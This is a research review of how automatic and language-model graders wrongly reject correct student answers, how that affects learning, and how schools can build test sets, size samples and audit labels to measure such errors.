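The most direct evidence on wrongly marked students comes from an introductory programming course at the University of Illinois. The course's automatic grader was much simpler than a language model. It used the single words and pairs of neighbouring words in a short written answer to estimate whether the answer was correct. But it was about as accurate as the teaching assistants, and it gave students a verdict and some model answers to compare with their own, much as a modern checker does.

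### The same question a second time

Li, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?*, asked students from this course to describe in plain English what short pieces of Python code do. They analyzed 36 students who took an online survey and 29 who answered the questions in an interview. To produce enough grading errors, the researchers rigged four questions so that the autograder always marked two answers correct and two incorrect, whatever the student wrote. The students then answered a slightly changed version of each question, for example with > in place of <, and got no feedback.

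Nobody can assign a student to write a correct answer, so the researchers couldn't randomise who experienced a false rejection. They adjusted for differences between students and questions with a statistical model, which gave these chances of answering the second version correctly:

| First answer and verdict | Survey | Interview |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, accepted | 67% | 67% |
| Correct, rejected | 36% | 62% |
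| Wrong, rejected | 37% | 40% |
| Wrong, accepted | 16% | 29% |

In the survey, students whose correct answers were rejected did no better the second time than students who had answered incorrectly. In the interviews, false rejections made no significant difference, but false acceptances did harm in both settings.

Li and colleagues suggest that having to explain their thinking protected interviewees. That is plausible, but different students volunteered for the two settings, and the survey estimate is based on only 19 false rejections.

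In 23 cases across both settings, a student gave a correct answer, had it rejected and then failed the second version. In 22 of them, the second answer still showed that the student understood the code, but the wording was often too vague to earn the mark. One student concluded from a rejection that the phrase "from list x" was unnecessary, left the input unspecified the next time, and lost the mark for that. In mathematics, a wrong rejection might lead a student to give up a sound method, but this study didn't test that.

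Students noticed false rejections far more often than false acceptances. Survey participants, who could click a button to report a possible mistake, reported 10 of 19 false rejections and 2 of 52 false acceptances. These counts are too low, because nearly half of the participants later said they had noticed errors without reporting them. Interviewees had to say whether they thought their answer was right, and they stood by it in 78% of false rejections. But students who recognised a false rejection did not do significantly better on the second version than those who believed it.

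### What students expect from an imperfect grader

*Attitudes Surrounding an Imperfect AI Autograder* (Hsu, Li and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of the same course, compared the grader's error rates with 70 students' estimates of them. The grader rejected 10% of correct answers, but the students' average guess was 48%. They guessed that it accepted 17% of wrong answers, close to the actual 15%, although 19 of the 22 interviewees had never considered that it might accept a wrong answer.

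When the grader marked an answer wrong, it was right 94% of the time, but students guessed 55%. A student who thinks nearly half of all rejections are mistaken has little reason to look for an error. Some interviewees based their guesses on their own experience and others on complaints they had heard from classmates. A few false rejections that students discuss widely could therefore weaken the effect of many accurate ones.

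Students who guessed a higher false rejection rate were more likely to call the grader unfair and to be dissatisfied with it on exams, but not on homework. This is only a correlation, and students who already disliked the grader may have guessed higher for that reason.

The grader also changed how some students worked. Over three quarters believed it searched for keywords. A few memorised model answers, and one wrote long answers to fit in as many keywords as possible, although longer answers mostly scored lower. Several interviewees resented spending time on this when they felt they already understood the code.

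### Revising an essay that was already right

Younger students seem just as ready to act on a false rejection. In *Potential Pitfalls of False Positives*, Dey, Gnesdilow and colleagues studied American eighth-graders who wrote essays about the physics of a roller coaster. A program, again not a modern language model, looked for six ideas in each essay and told the student which ones it found.

In the 60 first drafts that the researchers checked, the program missed 24 ideas that students had included and credited 67 that they hadn't. Students revised the relevant idea after 22 of the 24 false rejections, but after 15 of the 67 false acceptances. The paper's totals imply that they acted on 58 of the 81 accurate reports of a missing idea (72%), so they responded to false rejections at least as readily as to accurate ones. Perhaps students find it easier to rewrite an idea they already understand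 than to add one they don't.

The students revised their essays even though they knew that the program could be wrong and it displayed its confidence beside each judgment. Dey and colleagues don't report whether those revisions made the essays better or worse. They tested for effects on learning only with false acceptances, and found no significant link.

### Language models that give wrong feedback

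Experiments with language models have mostly tested wrong explanations rather than wrong verdicts. Li, Song and colleagues (*Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, 2025) planted factual errors in a statistics chatbot and found that most learners struggled to detect them. Stevens' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), a press release from Li's university, reports that the 177 participants had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error, even though they had a textbook, internet search and a small bonus for reporting problems. Those who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for those who didn't.

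These learners did worse at spotting errors than the Illinois students did with false rejections. One likely reason is that a student whose answer is rejected can check the verdict against their own reasoning, while someone asking about an unfamiliar topic has nothing to compare the reply with. A false rejection with a fluent but mistaken explanation may be closer to the second case. *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026) gives the example of a participant who changed a correct game theory answer to a wrong one after a model's incorrect suggestion.

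In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 252 learners to solve 12 maths problems with feedback that was always accurate, wrong half the time, or always wrong, or with no feedback. Learners whose feedback was always wrong improved more than those who got none. They also spent longer on the task and were more confused, which suggests they noticed the errors and worked things out for themselves.

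This is weak reassurance about a checker that makes occasional mistakes, because learners easily notice feedback that is always wrong but have less reason to question a system that is usually right. The group with errors in half of its feedback is the closer comparison, and the researchers report that it did not do significantly better than learners who got no feedback. As *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* also argues, errors that students notice are probably less harmful than convincing ones.

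Warning students that a tutor can be wrong has had modest effects. Nagashima, Hladký and Rief (2026), in *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, told some of 252 seventh-graders in Tokyo that their algebra tutor could make mistakes. Those students asked for 1.09 hints per step, compared with 0.75 for the others, but the two groups made about as many errors. The tutor never made a mistake, so the experiment can't show whether a warned student would contest a false rejection.

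Li, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* that shorter chatbot replies made logical errors easier to detect. When the chatbot always expressed uncertainty, fewer learners adopted its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. A checker that hedges every verdict would probably have similarly mixed effects on learning, because students couldn't tell which verdicts to doubt.

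There are very few observations of students reacting to a wrong verdict from a current model. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?*, a November 2026 study of computer science students, recorded four cases in which a tutor judged a correct answer incorrect. It found no consistent difference between students' reactions to tutors they thought were human and tutors they thought were AI. Four cases are far too few to show how such verdicts affect learning.

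### When software estimates mastery

A false rejection can affect students even if they ignore it, because some learning software uses the verdicts to decide what they do next. Bayesian knowledge tracing, a common method, keeps an estimate $m$ of the probability that a student has mastered a skill. It allows for slips, where a student who has mastered the skill answers wrongly (probability $s$), and for guesses, where a student who hasn't answers correctly (probability $g$). After each verdict, the new estimate is

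$$m_{\text{correct}} = \frac{m(1-s)}{m(1-s) + (1-m)g}, \qquad m_{\text{incorrect}} = \frac{ms}{ms + (1-m)(1-g)}.$$

The software then usually adds a little for what the student may have learned from the question.

Suppose the estimate is 0.80, with a slip probability of 0.10 and a guess probability of 0.20. The student answers correctly. If the checker accepts the answer, the estimate rises to 0.72/0.76, or about 0.95. If the checker rejects it, the estimate falls to 0.08/0.24, or about 0.33.

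If we leave out the allowance for learning, three accepted answers in a row would then raise the estimate to 0.69, then 0.91, then 0.98. If the software moves students on at 0.95, this student needs four questions in all. Without the false rejection, two would have been enough. Marking errors changed some students' mastery estimates in the Rori data too.

The drop is steep because the formula treats the verdict as certain. Software that allowed for a checker with a 5% false rejection rate and a 10% false acceptance rate would lower the estimate to 0.43 instead of 0.33. But an average false rejection rate is too low for students whose correct work the checker often rejects. With the original settings, each accepted answer multiplies the odds of mastery by 4.5 and each rejected one divides them by 8. If the checker rejects more than about 42% of a student's correct answers, the estimate tends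 to fall even though every answer is right, although the student could still pass on a lucky run of accepted answers. In the logic experiment, GPT-4.1 and o3 rejected valid alternatives at close to that rate.

A false acceptance distorts the estimate just as much in the other direction, but it's less likely to be corrected because it can push the estimate past the threshold, at which point the software stops giving the student questions. After a false rejection, the software gives more questions, so the student can recover.

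### Who is affected

The evidence on unequal effects is limited, especially for second-language writers. In the survey and interviews by Hsu and colleagues, 18 participants worried that the grader disadvantaged non-native English speakers, and fewer named any other group. The researchers didn't compare error rates between groups. In the chatbot experiment, Stevens reports that non-native English speakers and people with less experience of chatbots were less likely to report errors. Women and learners with less prior knowledge had larger drops in performance. If the same pattern holds for false rejections, second-language writers might be less likely to contest them, whether or not they receive more of them.

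There is better evidence that checkers treat unfamiliar methods harshly, though it doesn't identify which students use them. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* reports that the model sometimes gave lower marks when a student's approach differed greatly from the instructor's solution, even though the printed prompt says that a solution need not match. The model also penalised students for omitting steps that the course allowed them to skip. On solution quality, it agreed with graduate teaching assistants 67% of the time, compared with 87% agreement between graduate and undergraduate assistants. Students who learned another method at a previous school or in another country seem to be at particular risk, but none of these studies followed such students.

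It is also unclear whether weaker students suffer more. Li and colleagues expected this in their autograder study at Illinois but didn't find it for false rejections. Lower-performing students were slightly better at judging whether their answers were correct. In maths, by contrast, Steinbach and colleagues found that learners with more prior knowledge were better at recognising inaccurate feedback. About 68% of the Illinois participants expected an A, so few of them were really struggling. One struggling student, who wrote only wrong answers, said they didn't know enough to tell whether the grader was right and agreed with it by default.

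### Which error costs more

Li and colleagues recommend reducing false acceptances first when the aim is for students to master the material. A student whose wrong answer passes may never learn that it was wrong. In their study, 91 false acceptances led to a wrong answer on the second version, and in 55 of these the student repeated the original mistake or made more mistakes. Students also tend to skip the feedback once they see a positive mark, which makes false acceptances harder to catch. The course's instructors had instead tuned the grader to accept more wrong answers, partly because complaints about false rejections were easier to see than missed learning.

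The point about misconceptions is persuasive, but the study's data don't show that false acceptances did more harm overall. In the survey, a false rejection lowered the chance of a correct second answer by 31 percentage points and a false acceptance lowered it by 21, but these estimates are too uncertain to establish which effect was larger. False rejections were clearly less harmful only in the interviews, where students were asked to explain themselves, which rarely happens with homework.

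The total harm also depends on how many errors of each kind the checker makes. The invented checker from the beginning makes 40 false rejections and 20 false acceptances in a class with 800 correct answers out of 1,000. If the survey's effects carried over, the false rejections would lead to about 12 fewer correct answers later, and the false acceptances to about 4 fewer. With only 500 correct answers, the checker would make 25 false rejections and 50 false acceptances, leading to about 8 and 10 fewer. These figures are very rough, but they suggest that false rejections deserve more weight in a strong class than in a weak one. They also leave out lost trust, wasted time and students who give up, which these experiments didn't measure over the long term.

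### Practice, homework and exams

In ungraded practice, a false rejection mainly wastes a learner's time and lowers their confidence a little, and the alternative may be no feedback at all. In *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders*, Orgill, Rice and colleagues (2026) cite a study in which students who used a GPT-based grader wrote proofs that scored 11% better than those of students without it, although only about half were satisfied with it. They also ran a randomised trial with 155 students, telling one group how accurate a GPT-4 grader was and advising them to reword a rejected answer. This group rated the grader as more accurate than the control group did, but wasn't significantly more willing to have it grade a test.

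Unlimited attempts on homework let students recover marks lost to a false rejection, but they also give wrong answers more chances to be accepted. *Strategies for Deploying Unreliable AI Graders in High-Transparency High-Stakes Exams* (Azad, Chen and colleagues, 2020) measured this trade-off on a midterm in the Illinois course. Every student whose correct first answer was rejected got credit within three attempts, mostly on the second. But among students who never wrote a correct answer, the share who got credit rose from 14.9% after one attempt to 32.9% after three. Azad and colleagues suggest allowing two attempts, with a small penalty on the second.

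On a graded exam, a false rejection can lower a student's grade even if it doesn't harm their learning, so someone has to find it. Appeals weren't a reliable way to do that. After the three attempts, the grader had still marked 203 students wrong. Of these, 69 appealed, and 4 of the 69 were right. Another 3 students were right but didn't appeal, so an appeals process would have missed them. Azad and colleagues conclude that students can't tell when the grader has misjudged them, but seven misjudged students are too few to settle this.

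Course staff later re-marked every exam answer that the grader rejected, whether or not the student appealed. Habibullah and colleagues likewise say that consequential grades require human oversight. In EdSurge's *I Built an AI Grading Tool*, a teacher describes restoring points by hand when the tool missed work, usually because of a cropped screenshot or faint writing. Students challenged the tool much sooner than they would challenge the teacher, which the teacher welcomed.

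Teachers don't always correct a harsh mark when they see one, though. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave more than 1,300 teachers in Greece student work with a deliberately wrong score, labelled as coming from either an AI or a person (Monash University, *AI blind spot*). When the score was too harsh, the unfairness that remained after teachers revised it was 22% larger if the score was labelled as the AI's (The Educator, *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers*). When the score was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. A school that relies on teachers to catch false rejections could therefore have them mark the answer before they see the checker's verdict.

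## How to build a test set that exposes wrong rejections

Students and teachers both let some wrong verdicts pass, so a school or developer should look for false rejections before anyone relies on the checker. One way is to collect answers that teachers have judged correct, including the kinds that checkers tend to reject, and count how many the checker marks wrong.

One question can illustrate the whole procedure: "A tank fills at 3/4 litre a minute. How long does it take to put in 9 litres?" The reference solution is 9 ÷ 3/4 = 12, so 12 minutes.

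### Questions from the course

The questions should come from the course where the school will use the checker. In the Munich mock exam, two of the 38 tasks caused more than a third of the errors, and one of those tasks depended on a table from an earlier part. A general set of maths questions would probably have missed that problem. The test set therefore needs multi-part questions, tables and questions that offer a substitute value. Testers should also enter the answers through the product, because it may send the model less than the student sees.

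A model's scores on maths problems are a poor substitute for this test. Khan Academy's *Why We're Deeply Invested in Making AI Better at Math Tutoring* reports that its AI tutor, Khanmigo, sometimes misjudged whether a student was right even when its own calculation was correct.

### Correct answers in labelled groups

Past homework and exam scripts, with the names removed, are the best source of correct answers. The test set should include answers that an earlier marker or program rejected but a teacher now considers correct. Most scripts contain few unusual answers, so teachers will have to add some, for example by asking colleagues or students who learned maths in another country to solve the same questions. Teachers could also ask a language model to list possible methods and check each one themselves. DiCerbo writes in *Khanmigo Math Computation and Tutoring Updates* that Khan Academy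 has Khanmigo list all the ways a student may have reached an answer before it replies.

Each correct answer gets a group label and a wrong twin, which is a nearly identical answer that is wrong:

| Group | Correct answer | Wrong twin |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the reference | 9 ÷ 3/4 = 12, so 12 minutes | 9 ÷ 3/4 = 12, so 12 seconds |
| Equivalent form | 720 seconds | 72 seconds |
| Equivalent form | 0.2 hours | 0.12 hours |
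| Valid alternative | 3 litres take 4 minutes, so 9 litres take 12 minutes | 4 litres take 3 minutes, so 9 litres take 6.75 minutes |
| Terse | 9/.75=12 min | 9/.75=1.2 min |
| Second-language wording | For fill 9 litre it need 12 minute | For fill 12 litre it need 9 minute |
| Provided value | 9 × 1.5 = 13.5 minutes | 9 ÷ 1.5 = 6 minutes |
| Continuation from a slip | 9 × 1.25 = 11.25 minutes | 9 × 1.25 = 12 minutes |

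The last two groups need a question with two parts. Suppose part (a) asks how long one litre takes (1⅓ minutes), and the exam lets students without an answer use 1.5 minutes in part (b). A student who uses 1.5 correctly gets 13.5 minutes for part (b) and should receive full marks.

In the last row, the student wrongly answered 1.25 minutes in part (a) and then multiplied correctly. The final answer is wrong, so rejecting it is a false rejection only if the school gives credit for correct working after an earlier mistake. If it does, the test has to have the model mark part (b) alone. The wrong twin is useful here because it ends with the reference answer, 12 minutes, which doesn't follow from the student's own figures.

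A test set that varies only the formatting of answers is easy. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) tested its grader on invented cases such as exact answers, answers with an extra full stop, numbers with added zeros and whole numbers that were off by one. The grader made only three mistakes, each time accepting an empty answer. That is a good reason to include a few blank answers, but the result is little evidence of how the grader would treat the student who starts from "3 litres take 4 minutes".

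### Why each answer needs a wrong twin

A checker that accepts everything never makes a false rejection. If each correct answer in the test set has a wrong twin, testers can count a pair as passed only when the checker accepts the correct answer and rejects the wrong one. A checker that accepts everything or rejects everything then passes no pairs. A checker that accepts each answer at random with probability $q$ passes $q(1-q)$ of the pairs on average, which is at most 25%.

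Failed pairs also help explain the errors. If the checker rejects both 0.2 hours and 0.12 hours, it may be rejecting any answer in hours. If it accepts both, it probably isn't converting the units. Accepting 0.12 and rejecting 0.2 suggests it is matching the digits "12".

The twin should differ from the correct answer in as few ways as possible, or the checker could pass by noticing something irrelevant, such as length. Real student mistakes are better than invented ones. *Foundational ASSIST* (Worden, Heffernan and colleagues, 2026) includes a problem with the same arithmetic as the tank question, which asks how many batches of spice mix 9 cups of chili powder will make at 3/4 cup per batch. Students' wrong answers included 27, from multiplying 9 by 3, and 1/12, from turning the division upside down. Both would make good wrong answers to the tank question.

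A set like this has far more unusual answers than a real class, so its overall false rejection rate will usually be too high. To estimate the rate for a class, testers can weight each group by how common it is there. If group $g$ makes up a share $w_g$ of the correct answers and the checker rejects a share $r_g$ of that group, the class rate is

$$r = \sum_g w_g r_g.$$

Suppose 90% of a class's correct answers match the reference, 8% are equivalent forms and 2% are valid alternatives, and the checker rejects 1%, 10% and 40% of these groups respectively. It then rejects 2.5% of the class's correct answers, but would reject 17% of a test set with equal numbers from each group. A student who always works another way would have about 40% of their correct answers rejected.

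### Right answers reached by wrong reasoning

A student could also get the right number on the tank question with a method that makes no sense, such as "3 × 4 = 12" or "9 + 3 = 12". *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (Imran and Bulathwela, 2026) studies cases like these in 20,964 responses to 15 maths questions on Eedi, an online learning platform. Expert raters had labelled about 60% of the responses as correct with sound reasoning, 38% as wrong and 2% as correct with flawed reasoning.

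One question was (−8) − (−5). A student might subtract 5 from 8 and make the result negative because the question contains negative numbers. That gives the right answer, −3, but the same rule gives the wrong answer to (−5) − (−8). The (−8) − (−5) question and one on equivalent fractions accounted for 245 of the 343 cases of flawed reasoning.

The right verdict on these answers, as with the Rori student's "=6+6 =12", depends on whether the school counts the working. Labelling them all "correct" or all "incorrect" would count some verdicts as errors even when the checker had followed the school's instructions. Testers should give these answers their own label, leave them out of both main rates and report them separately.

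A separate figure also shows the wrong rejections that result from making a checker stricter about reasoning. Gemini 3 Flash detected 84% of the cases with flawed reasoning and wrongly flagged 6% of the correct answers with sound reasoning. Two Llama models detected about as many but wrongly flagged 32% and 45%. Because flawed reasoning behind a right answer is rare, Imran and Bulathwela estimate that even Gemini would raise about four false alarms for every real case. Their published rates imply that two or three of those four would involve students who reached the right answer through sound reasoning. The detection rates are based on only 61 cases, so small differences between models mean little.

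Imran and Bulathwela advise question writers to check whether known errors happen to give the right answer, and to change the numbers if they do. With 6 litres instead of 9, the tank takes 8 minutes, while the two wrong methods give 12 and 9. A test set could include both versions, since the 9-litre version is a good test of whether the checker reads the working.

### Two teachers and an audited key

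Two teachers should label every answer independently, without seeing the checker's verdicts. Their agreement shows how much of the checker's apparent error could come from unclear rules. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had a second person re-mark 50 solutions from high-school exams without seeing the first marks. The two marks were identical for 82% of the solutions and never differed by two points or more. Gemini 3 Pro matched the expert's mark on only 38% of all 224 solutions, and unclear marking rules can't explain a gap that large.

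When the two teachers disagree, they should discuss the answer and write down the rule they settle on. They might differ, for instance, on whether "12" without a unit answers the tank question. They should apply the rule to every similar answer and include it in the checker's instructions so that the checker can use it too. If they can't agree, they should put the answer in a separate group of disputed cases. Gohr and colleagues also reconciled two independent sets of marks before using them to judge their model.

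The teachers should also check the answer key, ideally by solving each question before they look at the key. A second check of the labels makes sense after the checker has run, since some apparent false rejections turn out to be labeling mistakes. The teachers should then review a sample of the accepted answers too. If they review only the rejections, every label they change from "correct" to "incorrect" will make the checker look better.

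A language model is a poor replacement for the second teacher. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) looked at tests made of paired sentences, one grammatical and one not. It identifies a risk that the validating model may share the tested model's preferences and so remove the items that the tested model would fail. A model that helped label the tank answers might likewise throw out an unusual correct answer for the same reason that the checker would reject it.

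### Five versions of the supplied solution

Running the same answers with different reference material helps testers find out why the checker rejects some of them. Everything else in the prompt should stay the same.

| What the checker receives | For the tank | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| No solution | The question only | Rejections that come from the model's own answer or from its dislike of a form |
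| Final answer | 12 minutes | Fewer rejections than with no solution suggest that the model was getting the question wrong |
| Full solution | 9 ÷ 3/4 = 12, so 12 minutes | More rejected alternatives than with the final answer suggest that the checker expects the teacher's method |
| Several solutions | Division, "3 litres take 4 minutes", and the answer in seconds | Fewer rejections than with one solution suggest that the reference was incomplete |
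| Deliberately wrong solution | 9 × 3/4 = 6.75, so 6.75 minutes | Whether the verdict follows the key or the model's own answer |

In the earlier experiments, giving the model more of the solution didn't reliably reduce false rejections, so the school has to measure the effect on its own questions.

The version with several solutions is the most likely to lead to a practical fix. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, judging 624 answers against references produced 66 errors that were too strict and only 5 that were too lenient, mostly because the references were incomplete. But testers should leave some of the test's alternatives out of the supplied solutions, because otherwise the checker only has to find a match. For the tank, they could supply "3 litres take 4 minutes" and leave out the method of a student who adds 3/4 repeatedly until reaching 9. If the checker accepts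 the first and still rejects the second, the longer list has helped only with the methods on it.

The wrong solution should contain a mistake that a teacher might plausibly make, such as multiplying instead of dividing. In Lee and colleagues' tests, random false references disrupted verdicts more than plausible ones did, so an unrelated answer such as "Tuesday" would be a poor guide to how a model responds to a teacher's mistake.

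With 6.75 minutes as the key, testers should submit both "12 minutes" and "6.75 minutes". A checker that follows the key will accept only 6.75, and one that relies on its own answer will accept only 12. In the earlier experiment, GPT-4o often rejected both kinds of answer. None of these results is a clear pass, and a school whose checker follows the key needs to audit its keys carefully. A safer response would be to report that the key looks wrong and leave the verdict to a teacher, and testers could add that option to the prompt.

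If the checker also writes feedback, another version of the test can give it the right verdict and ask only for the explanation. In *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation*, Petukhova, Nguyen and Kochmar (2026) tried this with a small Qwen model they had trained as a tutor. Its replies to correct student work were factually accurate 61% of the time when it was given only the conversation, and 75% when it was also told whether the student was right. GPT-5 judged the accuracy, so these figures are approximate. Misjudging the work seems to have caused some of the bad feedback, but a quarter of the replies were inaccurate even with the right verdict.

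Running every answer in all five versions can get expensive. Eight pairs for one question make 16 answers, and running each answer three times per version produces 240 verdicts. A school could run the full set only with the material its product will use, and try the other versions on a smaller sample.

### Repeat runs with a fixed model and prompt

Testers should have the model grade each answer several times, each time in a new conversation. *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* (2026) found that a model gave significantly different grades when earlier submissions were still in the conversation than when it graded each one separately. If the product marks a whole class in one conversation, testers should also do that, repeating the test with the answers in different orders.

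Many models have a temperature setting, which controls how random the output is. Setting it to zero makes verdicts change less often, but they still change. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's rate of changed verdicts fell from 13.3% to 2.8%, while GPT-4.1-mini's fell only from 13.9% to 7.9%. Some models can't be set to zero. The GPT-5 models used in *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026) couldn't go below a temperature of 1. When the same 23 students' homework was graded five times, one student's score from GPT-5 mini varied by 6.5 points.

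Testers should record the verdict on each answer, because totals can hide changes. When Schaus and Ronval had Gemini 3.8 Flash mark 435 geometry exams four times, 94.7% of the students got the same pass or fail result every time. But a student's total differed in about a third of the comparisons between two runs.

Getting the same verdict on repeated runs doesn't show that the verdict is right. In *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026), models' scores agreed almost perfectly across runs (kappa 0.89 to 0.97) but much less well with human raters' scores (0.56 to 0.75).

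The school should record the exact model version, prompt and settings, and keep them fixed during the test. Gohr and colleagues found that small changes in phrasing led to large changes in the grades. Habibullah and colleagues traced the damage from their "strict grader" preamble to two sentences, one asking for the minimum defensible score and the other forbidding partial credit. Replacing "harsh" with "fair" in front of those sentences made little difference. On their second exam, the same preamble improved the marks given by 7 of the 17 open-weight models, because those models had been too generous without it. A prompt that works well on one set of questions may therefore do harm on another, so a school that adjusts its prompt during testing needs a second set of answers not used for the adjustments.

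The finished set is also useful after the first test. Khan Academy runs its collection of tutoring examples after every fix, partly to catch old problems that have returned. It also monitored how often Khanmigo made maths errors in about 20 product tests between October 2025 and April 2026 (Khan Academy, 2026). A school should likewise compare its checker's false rejection and false acceptance rates for each group whenever the model or prompt changes.

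### Public datasets

Public data can add answers that a single school would rarely see. The dataset needs correct work by real students and something to compare it with, but many well-known collections lack one or the other.

CoMTA, from Khan Academy, is a good example. According to *Exploring Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues using LLMs* (2024), it contains 188 conversations between real students and Khanmigo, mostly about problems the students didn't know how to solve. *Conversational Learning Diagnosis via Reasoning Multi-Turn Interactive Learning* (2026) found clear goals in only 116 of them and describes a label for whether the student had mastered the question by the end. That label covers the whole conversation, so it doesn't show which of the student's answers were correct. Teachers would have to pick out the answers, label them and probably write reference solutions. The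 licence for Khan Academy's *tutoring accuracy dataset* (2024) allows internal, non-commercial evaluation, including tests of products a company plans to sell, but forbids training a model on the data or passing it on.

*MathDial* is much larger, but a language model played the students, and every conversation starts from a wrong solution. *Beyond Score Accuracy* uses computer science answers from JorGPT, a collection drawn from real university assessments. *Detecting Math Misconceptions* (Rittle-Johnson, Adler and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 52,000 student explanations for 15 maths questions, with scores from expert raters.

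| Dataset | Correct work by real students | Reference | Main limitation for this test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoMTA | Some, within conversations | No separate solutions described | Small, and mostly students who needed help |
| MathDial | None | Worked solution | Simulated students who start with a mistake |
| FoundationalASSIST | About 60% of 1.7 million responses | Correct answer | No working |
| Eedi responses | About 60% of 20,964 | Correct answer | Only 15 questions |
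| JorGPT | Yes, among 3,041 answers | Ideal answer | Grades from 0 to 10 instead of correct or incorrect |
| RealMath-Eval | Yes, among 224 solutions | Worked solution with marks for steps | Small, and advanced school maths only |
| AMMORE (Rori) | Yes, among 53,031 answers | Expected answer | Very short answers |
| MathEDU | 3,050 of 4,048 solutions | Worked solution | Only six students |

AMMORE and FoundationalASSIST are the most useful for equivalent forms, and MathEDU and RealMath-Eval are better for alternative methods.

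The labels in these datasets need checking too. In FoundationalASSIST, a student who looks at the solution first gets a score of 0, even if the answer they then type is right. Testers who use that score as a label would count a checker's correct verdicts on those right answers as false acceptances. The data record whether the student revealed the answer, so testers can remove these cases.

### Simulated students

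A language model can write hundreds of student answers in a few minutes, but they tend to be more correct, more orderly and wordier than real students' work.

*Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated replies with what real middle-school students wrote at the same point in a maths tutoring conversation. Real replies averaged about 4 words, while those from one version of GPT-4.1 averaged 11. When the real student had made a mistake, models with ordinary prompts made the same mistake only 1% to 3% of the time. GPT-4.1 did so only 19% of the time even when given a summary of how that student had behaved in the conversation.

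Simulated answers in a test set only need to cover roughly the same range as real ones, not predict a particular student's mistake, but they don't seem to do even that. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026), real Norwegian pupils got 69% of the questions on a reading test right, while models told to answer like them got nearly all of them right. More capable models imitated the pupils less well, so a newer model may not solve the problem.

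Teachers may not be able to tell simulated student answers from real ones by reading them. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), human annotators took 84% of the model-written programs for student work and rated their errors as more plausible than the real ones. But the simulated errors were mostly neat, single mistakes of a few kinds, while over a quarter of the real programs didn't fit any of the study's named categories. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) also warns that convincing language can hide unrealistic behaviour. Training a simulator on real learners' records may help. *StudentSim* (2026) does this, but still calls the validity of simulated students an open question.

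Simulated answers can make a checker look better than it is. Mao and colleagues had four models mark 224 real exam solutions and 224 written by language models for the same problems. Gemini 3 Pro's mark was off by two points or more on 29% of the real solutions and 13% of the simulated ones. The gap was much smaller for DeepSeek-V3.2 (49% and 43%), which marked both kinds badly. Most of Gemini's large errors on real solutions were overly generous marks rather than wrong rejections, but 28% involved skipped steps or unusual formatting, which are common in terse but correct answers.

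A model can still suggest wrong twins and methods that the teachers hadn't thought of. For the tank, it might propose an answer in hours and minutes or a table of litres against time. Teachers should label these suggestions like any other answer, and testers should report the results for real and simulated work separately. If the checker accepts nearly all the simulated alternatives but rejects many of the real ones, the school should base its decision on the real ones.

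## How many answers to test, what rate to accept and how to start

A checker that rejects 5% of correct answers would still accept all 50 correct answers in a school's test set about 8% of the time. A school can therefore use 50 answers to identify a very bad checker, but not to confirm that a checker is good.

### How many correct answers to test

If a checker's true false rejection rate is $r$ and its errors are independent, it gets through $n$ correct answers without a rejection with probability $(1-r)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%. At any higher rate, the test would have turned up at least one rejection more than 95% of the time. Solving for $r$ gives

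$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a model rejects none of 50 correct answers, the test supports only the claim that it wrongly rejects fewer than about 6% of correct answers. Supporting a rate below 1% takes about 300 correct answers, also with no rejections.

Most checkers will reject something. Three rejections in 300 correct answers give a measured rate of 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.2% to 2.9%, so the true rate could be nearly three times as high. This table shows how many correct answers a test needs before its 95% upper limit falls below a given rate:

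| False rejections found | Rate below 5% | Rate below 2% | Rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 149 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 236 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 313 | 628 |
| 3 | 153 | 386 | 773 |

Testers should choose the number of answers before they start, because adding answers until the result looks good makes the calculated upper limit on the error rate too low. Marking the same 100 answers three times doesn't count as testing 300, because a checker that rejects a correct answer once will probably reject it again. The same calculation applies to wrong answers, so supporting a claim that the false acceptance rate is below 1% also takes about 300 wrong answers with none accepted.

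Estimates are less certain when testers look at each kind of answer separately. A school that splits 300 correct answers evenly between seven groups, such as terse answers and valid alternatives, has about 43 in each. Even if the checker accepts all 43 valid alternatives, its false rejection rate for that group could still be 7%. It makes sense to include fewer answers that match the reference, which checkers rarely reject, and more from the groups where checkers often fail.

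### Answers to the same question are not independent

The formula above assumes that each answer provides new information, which isn't true when errors cluster in a few questions, as they did in the Munich mock exam.

Survey statisticians correct for this with the within-question correlation, $\rho$. It is 0 if verdicts on the same question are no more alike than verdicts on different questions, and 1 if the checker always accepts or rejects all correct answers to a question together. With $m$ answers per question, $n$ answers carry about as much information as

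$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For 600 correct answers, 20 for each of 30 questions, and a correlation of 0.3, this is 600/6.7, or about 90. If the checker rejected none of the 600, the upper limit would be about 3.3% instead of 0.5%.

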